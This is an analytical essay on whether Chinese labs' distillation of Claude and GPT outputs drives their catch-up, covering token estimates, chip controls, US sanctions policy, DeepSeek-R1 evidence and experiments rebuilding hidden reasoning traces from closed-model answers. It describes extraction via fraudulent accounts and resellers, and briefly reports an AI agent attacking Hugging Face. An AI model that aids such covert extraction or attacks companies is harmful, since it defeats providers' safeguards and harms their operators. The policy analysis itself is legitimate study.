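One of Anthropic's premises fits badly with this. Anthropic says that extraction at scale requires advanced chips, whereas CNAS says that distillation spares Chinese labs' chips. A rough calculation helps to sort this out. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens. If a student uses 32 billion parameters per token and learns from 100 billion tokens of bought text, that makes

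$$6\times(32\times10^{9})\times10^{11}\approx1.9\times10^{22}$$

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, so a cluster of 750 would finish in about 18 hours. Pretraining the same model on 45 trillion tokens, the number Thinking Machines used for Inkling, would take 450 times as long, or eleven months.

Chip controls therefore do little to prevent the copying itself. They limit how much pretraining a lab can do before copying and how much reinforcement learning it can do afterward. The argument survives in a modified form, that a lab with few chips can copy but cannot make full use of what it copies. That still supports chip controls, but it also means they cannot substitute for measures against copying, which is the conclusion CNAS wants.

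### How much text the labs took

The argument now depends on its second step, the claim that copying accounts for much of the progress. To show that the amount of copying matters, CNAS compares it with DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens. Lambert estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for the three labs Anthropic identified, and CNAS writes that even a third of that would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude".

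That overstates the difference. A third of the total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, and the labs did not take equal shares. The table uses Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for each lab, including Alibaba.

| Lab | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 times |
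| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 times |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 45–113 times |

If only one token in five came from Claude, as assumed earlier, MiniMax still got 4 to 10 times as much text as R1's set contained. Even DeepSeek's small share could have made up a noticeable part of a set the size of R1's. These amounts are large enough to matter for fine-tuning. But the amounts alone aren't enough to work out how much the text improved any model, because Anthropic has not disclosed how much of it the labs kept after filtering or what else they trained on.

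CNAS also argues from the labs' behaviour that distillation works. They are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and if distillation were not paying off, "it would be a remarkable strategic error". MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude supports this. But distillation is so cheap that even a small benefit would justify it. At the $10 million per month assumed earlier, a campaign costing $4 million pays for itself if it saves twelve days. The labs' persistence shows that they expect to gain something, but not whether they expect to gain two weeks or a year.

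CNAS cites other evidence. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that the practice is widespread. Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved some publicly available models on particular benchmarks. CNAS also cites the shortage of Chinese data vendors that Xu noticed.

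Remler and Hayum acknowledge that nobody can measure the effect directly. That would require training a Chinese lab's model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores can't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in software engineering than in the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, which could be because software skills are easier to copy or because the labs put their limited resources into skills that sell. CNAS argues that policymakers cannot wait for complete information, but this judgement about the harm of delay is not evidence of how much distillation helps.

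### Whether the gap moves with the copying

If copying drives catch-up, the gap should shrink when labs copy more and grow when they copy less. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), another Washington think tank, published figures in October that allow a crude check. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that the four accused labs had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 accounts. It sets these figures beside the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines over 50 benchmarks into one score. By SCSP's approximate reading of the index's chart, the best Chinese model was 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and 3 points behind in January 2025, when R1 came out. The gap then widened to about 9 points by November 2025. A later comparison puts Kimi K3 at 158 and Claude Fable 5 at 163.

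This timing does not help the case much. The federal agencies date the campaigns they describe from "at least late 2024", but most of the narrowing came earlier, and the gap then grew while those campaigns were under way. Proponents can answer that earlier copying went unnoticed, or that the gap would have grown even more without copying. SCSP itself says, "Convergence does not establish causation." It recognises that Chinese labs have made real engineering gains, and that benchmark scores cannot separate those from the effects of distillation.

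Better evidence arrived in November 2026, when the supply of outputs to copy had begun to shrink. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. On 26 November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If copying drives catch-up, such delays are to be expected, and this account comes from someone on the followers' side with no obvious reason to flatter American labs.

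This account still comes from one anonymous source, and "partly" allows for other causes. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and a model that large can be late for many reasons. Z.AI also kept improving its models in the meantime. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

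Citing Reuters, Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot turned to those companies' models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If so, Moonshot still thinks a rival's outputs are worth the trouble, and its switch shows why supporters of a crackdown want the labs to act together.

### What supporters want done

Each company sees only part of a campaign. When someone uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers not to share their prompts with the model's developer. Routing services such as OpenRouter pass requests to many models and can hide who sent them. The Chinese resellers, known as "transfer stations", use stolen or fraudulent credentials and servers that are often in Hong Kong or Singapore. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude access had completed over 50,000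 transactions on Chinese shopping platforms. Another service lists banned accounts as an ordinary business expense.

CNAS's proposed remedies act on different parts of the follower's calculation set out earlier, in which distilling is worthwhile if $v\,m > c + pF$. Sharing information raises $p$, the chance of punishment. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that labs may exchange technical warning signs without breaking antitrust or privacy law. The labs would put coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts into a common database, much as internet companies do with terrorist material. Changing one word of a prompt completely changes an ordinary fingerprint, so the labs would need a kind that also recognises near-copies. The Frontier Model Forum could run the database, but xAI is not a member.

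Action against the resellers raises $c$, the cost of access. CNAS asks the Commerce Department to put them on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and other departments to pursue them for fraud. Sanctions raise $F$, the loss if a lab is punished. The president would first bar American companies from serving the accused labs and then, if the labs carried on, cut them off from the American financial system. Putting a lab on the Entity List may not stop American companies from serving it, because the Commerce Department does not currently treat API access as something it can control. CNAS therefore wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department that power.

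CNAS aims all of this at foreign adversaries, and counts unauthorised distillation as "adversarial" only when the resulting model is for such an adversary or a company under its jurisdiction. xAI's use of OpenAI's models would not qualify. That definition makes sense for a paper on national security, but it leaves out part of the commercial problem, because a leading lab also loses customers to American copies.

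### What Washington has done and how Beijing has replied

The White House adopted much of the diagnosis in a memorandum of 23 April, NSTM-4. In it, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate campaigns to distil American models. He promised to share information with American companies and to look for ways to hold the offenders accountable. ASIS International reports that Kratsios also argued that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. This claim is more modest than the one about catch-up, because if the copies only appear to match the originals, the real gap is wider than the scores suggest.

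The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would have the State Department keep a public list of foreign companies that carry out such campaigns, require a formal decision on whether to blacklist each one, and authorise sanctions. A Chinese article from July, Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), states that the full House has passed the bill, though Huxiu may have confused this with the committee vote. The bill was apparently still not law in mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged the government to pass it. In October, members of both parties introduced a milder bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for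 distillation attacks*).

Officials threatened sanctions after the White House accused Moonshot in July of building Kimi K3 with the help of Anthropic's Fable model, but they have not yet acted on the threat. By 15 October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese lab for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu is on the Entity List, but for other reasons. The government has restricted Chinese labs in other ways, by ordering federal civilian agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI and by limiting the labs' access to chips abroad.

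The chip rule took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in third countries, which the older controls did not prevent. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that anyone shipping American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre provides companies from China or other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 H100s. By the calculation above, that is enough to fine-tune a model on 100 billion bought tokens in a day, but far too little to pretrain a competitive one quickly. The rule therefore mainly limits pretraining, where copying helps the labs least. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. If both Z.AI and Moonshot slow down in 2027, it will be hard to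 separate the effect of the chip rule from that of better defences against distillation.

The day after the rule took effect, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint report finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. In the same finding, the committees complain that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models, which means that not all of the American contribution comes from distillation. They also warn that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The committees received classified briefings and their report has a classified annex, so officials may have better evidence than they have published.

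China's Ministry of Commerce has consistently rejected the accusations. In July, it answered the threat of sanctions by accusing Washington of "AI hegemony", according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). It pointed out that leading Chinese and American models are released close together, presumably to suggest that there is little time to copy one from the other. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter and accused the United States of double standards, since some American companies have disclosed that they distil Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but also offered to discuss the subject in the AI talks that the two heads of state had agreed to hold (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes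 U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). In October, it also objected to the ban on Chinese AI in federal agencies.

The ministry has not specified its countermeasures. It could withhold the open-weight models that American companies rely on. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such a restriction would hurt American startups that build on Kimi or Qwen, and the Chinese labs would lose the foreign users they won through open releases.

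## The case that followers would catch up anyway

Several model developers think Washington overestimates how much distillation helps Chinese labs. They accept that learning from Claude and GPT helps, but expect that the labs would lose only a little time without it. Nathan Lambert has argued this since Anthropic's accusations in February. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra was blunter in June, denying that distillation is the main driver of Chinese progress. Both have something to lose from strict rules, since Millidge says Zyphra distils too, and Lambert's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models. They also know from experience how much work a lab still has to do after it obtains a rival's outputs.

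### What remains after the borrowed text

In August, Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today* that labs use a rival's outputs mainly in supervised fine-tuning and in mid-training, the late part of pretraining. The student model learns a first version of a behaviour from this text. It also picks up the teacher's manner and sometimes its name, which is how Lambert explains why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude. This suggests that a model has trained on Claude's outputs, but reveals little about where its ability comes from.

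A fine-tuning set needs roughly a million prompts with good replies. Lambert thinks the prompts are now often the hardest part, especially those with an environment where the model can practise later, and a rival's API doesn't supply these. A lab must then generate and filter more examples of its own before starting reinforcement learning. In Lambert's outline of GLM-5's training, Zhipu followed fine-tuning with three rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, agentic work and general use.

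If copied text were enough, any lab could match GLM or Kimi by fine-tuning on their outputs, but nobody has, as Lambert and Brand (who works at Prime Intellect, an American AI company) point out in *Open models recap*. Nvidia has come as close as anyone to trying, since its Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Yet *Podcast #21* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts American open-weight models at eight to nine months behind the best closed ones until recently, and Chinese models at four to six. A supporter of the crackdown could reply that each lab may trail the models it learns from, since Nvidia learns from Chinese models and Moonshot allegedly learns from Claude.

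The best reply is that copying helps most with new skills, as Lambert himself believes. In August he gave the example of CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead, and in the July podcast he put the gain at "a few months on a specific domain". That is modest, but the leading labs keep moving into new domains, and a follower can gain a few months in each.

### Attempts that a lab has to make itself

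Reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts, which a follower can't get from a rival. Millidge adds that training on another model's text is harmful at this stage, because the student learns from examples it would not have written. If reinforcement learning produces a growing share of a model's ability, the share that a rival can supply must shrink.

The recipes have moved that way. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe the standard of 2022 and 2023 as fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the centrepiece. In 2026, labs began to train many specialist models and merge them into one, by a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student writes a text $y$ itself, a specialist teacher assigns a probability to each token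 of it, and training typically minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y\sim p_S}\left[\sum_t \log\frac{p_S(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{p_T(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}\right]$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's probability. This is distillation in close to the 2015 sense, so it works with a lab's own specialists or an open-weight model, but not with a closed model behind an API.

Supporters of a crackdown can argue that reinforcement learning needs some early successes to build on, and that bought solutions provide them. Millidge responds that a lab can sample many attempts from its own model, fine-tune on the correct ones and repeat, which he calls "a bit inefficient". It is very inefficient on hard problems. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, at 6,000 tokens each, writes 6 million tokens for every correct solution, while a capable teacher might need only 6,000. But Millidge says a lack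 of early successes is rarely what holds a lab back. Labs struggle more with building varied environments that a model can't cheat in, and with programs that misjudge answers, and they have to solve those problems themselves.

The analyst Ben Thompson has argued, contrary to Lambert, that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a follower can use the strongest models to grade its student model's attempts. Lambert dislikes this argument, though he sympathises with Thompson's conclusion that Congress should let American companies distil. In the July podcast he objected that a large run contains tens of millions of attempts, and that grading them with Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 would be "insanely expensive".

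The expense depends on the task. Grading 30 million short attempts with Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about $1 million, as calculated earlier. An agentic attempt might run to 100,000 tokens, though, and Fortune (2026) gives Fable's output price as $50 per million tokens, twice that of Opus 4.6. If its input price is also double, at $10, the bill comes to

$$30\text{ million}\times100{,}000\times\frac{\$10}{1\text{ million}}=\$30\text{ million}$$

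Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, so it could pay that. Lambert and Brand's objection about speed is stronger. Training has to wait for the grades, so a lab wants a fast grader running on or near its own chips. Lambert and Brand also doubt that a rival's best model would grade better than a model the lab tailored to the task.

### DeepSeek's account of R1

Much of the evidence that a lab can do without a rival's reasoning comes from DeepSeek, one of the accused labs. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues took DeepSeek's base model, V3-Base, skipped fine-tuning and rewarded it only for correct final answers in the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, answered 77.9% of problems correctly on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students,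 up from 15.6% before the training. Its traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers built R1 separately, starting with a few thousand fine-tuning examples in a more readable style.

| Model | How DeepSeek trained it | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining only | 15.6% | not reported |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base plus reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 50.0% |
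| R1 Dev1 | V3-Base plus fine-tuning on thousands of examples | 59.0% | 57.5% |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| R1 | Further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 79.8% | 65.9% |

R1-Zero supports the case made by Millidge, who complains that people have ignored it since the first reasoning models. But the results in the Dev1 row support the other side. Fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand examples produced most of the improvement in mathematics, and in programming it beat all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says it trained other models on reasoning distilled from what R1-Zero had developed. Somebody therefore had to do the reinforcement learning first, but a lab that obtains the resulting traces can get much of the benefit with much less training. DeepSeek reached a similar conclusion about small models after one trained on R1's outputs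 beat the same model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Lambert responds that labs have greatly expanded reinforcement learning since then, so fine-tuning now contributes less.

OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models for R1. DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from those models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. In the paper's supplementary information, DeepSeek says it trained R1's base model, V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data. It concedes that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

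To find out whether reinforcement learning works without exposure to a reasoning model's traces, DeepSeek repeated the experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba had released that base model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, so it could not have seen o1's traces. After about 10,000 training steps, it solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. So reinforcement learning can start without a reasoning model's traces, though the resulting score was far below R1's. The base model may still have trained on worked solutions by older models such as GPT-4, since these were already common online.

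Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, reviewed the paper and could not be completely sure that R1 was trained without OpenAI examples. But other labs' attempts to reproduce the method persuaded him that DeepSeek probably didn't need them.

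The doubts concern V3-Base. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that reinforcement learning moves a correct answer to the top if it is already among the model's likely guesses. If V3-Base had a 15.6% chance of solving each problem, the formula used earlier gives it a 93% chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. Rivals' answers on the web may have contributed to that ability, but DeepSeek has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company can measure how much. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a blog post about a critical review of the study, lists opaque disclosure among the complaints.

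DeepSeek's denial is also narrow. It covers V3-Base's pretraining and R1's reasoning examples, but not the part of V3's ordinary fine-tuning set that R1 learned from. It also predates Anthropic's accusation about Claude.

Microsoft is a second example. Millidge says it deliberately developed a recent model's reasoning from scratch, though he doubts it could remove every trace of other models' reasoning from its training text, because such traces are now all over the internet.

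### Whether the strongest model is the best teacher

Open research has not borne out the claim that a follower learns most from the strongest model, which the case for policing Claude and GPT assumes. Lambert says the leading public fine-tuning set for reasoning was generated by QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model. Many researchers have tried replacing its answers with those of a newer model, such as GLM-5.2, but this has not made the student model better. Lambert suspects that the students' mid-training resembles Qwen too closely for another teacher's style to fit. He says that even with API access to the reasoning traces of Claude and Gemini, he wouldn't know whether training on them would make Olmo smarter.

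This shows that public research teams haven't worked out how to use a stronger teacher. It is weaker evidence about Moonshot or MiniMax, which have more people and money. Lambert himself expects the Chinese labs have innovated here, and MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude suggests it thought a stronger teacher was worth having.

A follower cut off from Claude could train on open-weight models instead. These are now good enough to teach most skills, their owners often permit it, and Lambert suggests that they may be easier to learn from because researchers can modify them. This option helps a lab in the middle of the field more than one at the front. Moonshot already makes the best open-weight model, so only a closed model could teach it skills that open models lack. A lab that trains on open models may also still be learning from Claude indirectly, as Thinking Machines may have done through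 Kimi.

### How far 150,000 exchanges go

Anthropic listed DeepSeek first in its February post, although it attributed only 150,000 exchanges to the company. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects called this "only scratching the surface" of a serious experiment and predicted a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He guessed that a small team had run the campaign without most of the company knowing.

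Lambert later put the size of a fine-tuning set at about a million prompts, so DeepSeek's 150,000 requests would be 15% of one, which is not negligible. R1's first fine-tuning step used only thousands of examples. Anthropic could also count only the requests it detected, and Lambert acknowledges that the labs may have used Claude or other American models in ways nobody tracked. But many of DeepSeek's requests were for grades or politically safe answers, so the number of usable reasoning examples must have been smaller.

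Lambert concedes that the 150 to 400 billion tokens he estimated for the other two labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, "could meaningfully improve" a model's later training. He still would not call distillation a crucial factor, least of all one that outsiders could convert into months of catch-up. Counting exchanges may also overstate their variety, because an agent sends many requests during a long task. If MiniMax's tasks took 50 exchanges each, its 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 tasks.

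### What the labs could do instead

If followers could no longer get outputs from closed models, they could pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, as American labs do. Millidge thinks China has plenty of people who could do this work, and that labs, including his own, prefer to distil because it is much cheaper and easier. Xu found hardly any such industry in China this spring, but thinks demand would create one and expects a cut-off to be a temporary setback. By July, only months after his own visit, Lambert was hearing of new Chinese companies selling data.

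Chinese labs also have advantages that don't come from Claude. Lambert and Brand describe teams of 200 or 300 people, mostly in their mid-twenties, who concentrate on one model. These labs serve far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, which leaves more of their chips free for training. Lambert also believes they gained a lot of computing power in late 2025 and early 2026, through smuggled chips and data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in November that Moonshot is probably as skilled as the American labs and lacks only computing power and customers. He noted that Meta and xAI have spent more than the Chinese labs but have still regularly fallen behind them.

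The shortcut is still valuable, because a data industry takes time to build and the November chip rule closes off much of the foreign computing power. Supporters of a crackdown believe that even a few months' lead over China is worth having, so a temporary setback for Chinese labs would be enough to meet their goal.

### The objection to restrictions

Lambert wants the leading labs to stop outsiders from extracting reasoning they meant to hide, and considers this important for the American lead, but he objects to the name "distillation attack". In *The distillation panic*, published in May, he argues that the offence is jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules), hacking or disguising one's identity, and that people should call it abuse, because otherwise the public and Congress will associate a standard method with crime. Distillation is indeed standard, and Hugging Face's *Distillation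 in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds it widely used in training this year's leading models.

Lambert's example shows how hard it would be to write a rule against distillation. Suppose a team uses GPT to convert some sample PDF files into clean text, and trains a small model on the results. The small model then converts a huge number of documents, and the team trains a new language model on that text. It is unclear whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT, since the team used GPT's outputs but the new model wasn't trained on them directly. A ban broad enough to cover this case would cover much of academic AI research.

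Lambert does not expect Congress to ban open models outright. He fears vague rules and paperwork that would be manageable for a large company but too much for a university group, while Chinese labs carry on as before. He also thinks that distributed access makes distillation almost impossible to stop completely, and that restricting chip sales would achieve far more.

American companies that build on Chinese models have the most to lose. Fortune reports that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. One attraction is price, as a million output tokens cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and $50 from Fable. According to the Chinese ministry's statement translated by CSET, nearly 200 American startups have urged Washington not to cut off their access. Lambert and Brand add a security argument. When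 an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July, the company tried to analyse the attack with GPT and Claude, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it had to use GLM.

Supporters of a crackdown can answer some of these objections. The proposals described in the previous section mostly target foreign companies and resellers, and would not restrict an American university's experiments. Lambert is also less worried than he was in May that Chinese open models have no substitute. He was pleasantly surprised by Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind the closed leaders, although its licence includes a revenue share. The indirect risk remains, because a company that builds on Kimi can't know whether Washington will sanction Moonshot.

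*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should establish how much distillation contributes to the threat before committing to new restrictions. CNAS considers the matter too urgent to wait for complete information. They disagree about whether the leading labs should bear the risk of Washington waiting or the users of open models should bear the risk of it acting wrongly.

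### The charge of a double standard

Anthropic's complaint drew immediate mockery, and Lichtenberg put "How the turn tables" in his headline. The leading labs built their models on books, articles and web pages, most of whose authors never agreed to it. Critics ask why a lab that took other people's writing should be able to forbid others from training on its models' output.

Anthropic answers that distillation is "a widely used and legitimate training method" and that it objects to fraudulent accounts and broken terms. That fairly describes the alleged conduct, since a Chinese lab that hides behind thousands of false accounts has deceived a seller. But it doesn't fully answer the charge, which is about permission, because an author whose book a lab took from a pirate site didn't give permission either.

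Millidge extends the comparison to paid experts, arguing that Western labs distil from people just as Chinese labs distil from Western labs. But the experts consent and are paid, so his comparison explains why a follower prefers the cheaper source but doesn't justify taking from it without permission. The web pages in V3-Base's training set are a closer parallel. If OpenAI may train on whatever it finds on the web, it is hard to see why DeepSeek may not, even if ChatGPT wrote some of the pages.

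Calling distillation theft makes the labs' position harder to defend. In July, Kratsios described Moonshot's alleged distillation as "stealing proprietary US technology", and a State Department official called it a heist. Several AI experts replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days since Fable's release. Even if the experts are right, the labs can still complain of fraud and breach of contract, as Anthropic did.

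The Chinese Commerce Ministry's charge of a double standard is weak when the model's owner had invited distillation, as with Thinking Machines and Kimi. Musk's admission about xAI makes the charge stronger, because the White House memorandum covers only foreign entities. Supporters of a crackdown can defend singling out foreign entities on national security grounds, but not by arguing that copying a competitor's model is theft.

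## What a rival's reasoning adds to a student model

People who argue about how much copying helps Chinese labs can't rerun those labs' training without the copied text. Researchers can, however, train a small model with and without a teacher's reasoning and compare the results. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) defines what such a comparison should measure. If $s_0$ is the student before training, $c$ a set of questions with traces and answers, and $c_\varnothing$ the same set without the traces, then the traces are worth

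$$U = M\big(\text{Train}(s_0, c)\big) - M\big(\text{Train}(s_0, c_\varnothing)\big)$$

where $M$ is the score on some test. Both runs use the same questions, answers, settings and number of updates, so only the traces differ. The value of $U$ depends on the student and on the test, so the same traces can be worth a lot to one model and nothing to another.

### A thousand traces, and the choice of teacher

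Early in 2025, the s1 project fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The student's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15, and to 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer. DeepSeek used far more text, about 800,000 examples. Its 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the same problems, compared with 47.0% for a model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone.

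A thousand examples can hardly have taught s1's student much mathematics. It probably had the mathematical knowledge already and learned to work for longer and check its results. An experiment in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) supports this reading. The researchers had their own teacher model answer s1's questions, then trained two students on the replies. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters improved from an average of 70.0% to 79.6% on three mathematics tests, almost as much as with the researchers' usual question set. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters did not improve, scoring 35.0% on the easiest test, against 35.6% before this training.

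The student also has to suit the teacher. OpenThoughts found that QwQ-32B, which wrote its public set of reasoning examples, taught better than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on reasoning tests. Lambert says the Olmo 3 team has also struggled to switch to stronger teachers. Javaheri and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model four different teachers.

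| Teacher | GSM8K (school problems) | Minerva (harder) | MATH500 (harder) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 63.6% | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| The student's own base model after reinforcement learning | 88.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning | 89.0% | 75.9% | 75.4% | 80.1% |
| A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 | 87.4% | 71.5% | 69.4% | 76.1% |
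| Qwen3-14B | 83.5% | 41.5% | 38.2% | 54.4% |

Training on traces from the newest teacher, Qwen3-14B, made the student worse than it was with no teacher. Length may explain part of this, because the tests cut off each reply at 2,048 tokens, and a student that imitates long traces can reach that limit before it gives an answer. That would also explain why the student got worse only on the two harder tests, which call for longer reasoning. But length doesn't explain why the teacher of the student's own size worked as well as the one twice as large. *TraceForge* (2026) extends the idea of a good fit between teacher and student with a method that produces traces in the style of the student's own model family.

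### Traces rebuilt from answers

The owners of closed models hide the models' reasoning traces, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a student model could learn from plausible substitutes. A helper model, trained on an open model's traces, wrote reasoning that led from each question to GPT-5.4 mini's answer. This reasoning did not have to match the hidden trace for the test, and nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it did.

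The researchers used 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic, and paid OpenAI $173 for the replies. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither built as a reasoning model. They were tested on MATH500 (competition mathematics), JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Each cell gives Qwen's score first, then Llama's.

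| Training text | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2% / 42.1% | 28.3% / 16.6% | 28.9% / 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% / 13.0% | 27.6% / 6.3% | 0.8% / 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8% / 16.4% | 1.6% / 5.5% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| Traces by a weak open model | 63.2% / 48.8% | 19.7% / 11.3% | 22.9% / 9.1% |
| Traces rebuilt with the weak model's help | 73.2% / 48.3% | 31.6% / 16.8% | 25.6% / 10.2% |
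| Traces by R1 | 72.2% / 59.6% | 43.7% / 23.8% | 33.2% / 9.8% |
| Traces rebuilt with R1's help | 76.0% / 52.4% | 43.7% / 19.9% | 28.9% / 10.0% |

Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 before any of this training. Training on rebuilt traces raised its score to 52.4%, while training on summaries and answers lowered it to 16.4%, so only 10 of the 36 points between the two results are improvement. Similarly, Qwen's 31.6% on JEEBench is well above the 19.7% it reached with the weak model's traces, but only 3 points above its score without training.

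A follower could also learn from a teacher whose owner permits training, such as R1. Averaged over both students and all three tests, traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's replies with R1's help gave scores 1.9 points lower than R1's own traces did. There was little to gain from the closed model here, because R1 is about as good. R1 scores 91.6% on MATH500 and 87.1% on JEEBench, against 91.4% and 85.1% for GPT-5.4 mini. For a follower with only the weak model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini's replies gave scores an average of 5.1 points higher than the weak model's own traces did. Zhang and colleagues expect the method to help most when the closed teacher is much stronger than any open model the follower can use. Moonshot would be in that position with Claude.

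### How close the substitutes come

Zhang and colleagues could compare rebuilt traces with real ones because they used R1 as the teacher. On JEEBench, Qwen scored 21.6% after training on R1's answers alone, 36.3% with traces rebuilt with the weak model's help, and 43.7% with R1's real traces. $U$, the gain from real traces over answers alone, was therefore 22.1 points, and rebuilt traces recovered two thirds of it. That share varied widely, and Llama recovered only 40% of the gain on MATH500 but did slightly better on JEEBench with rebuilt traces than with real ones.

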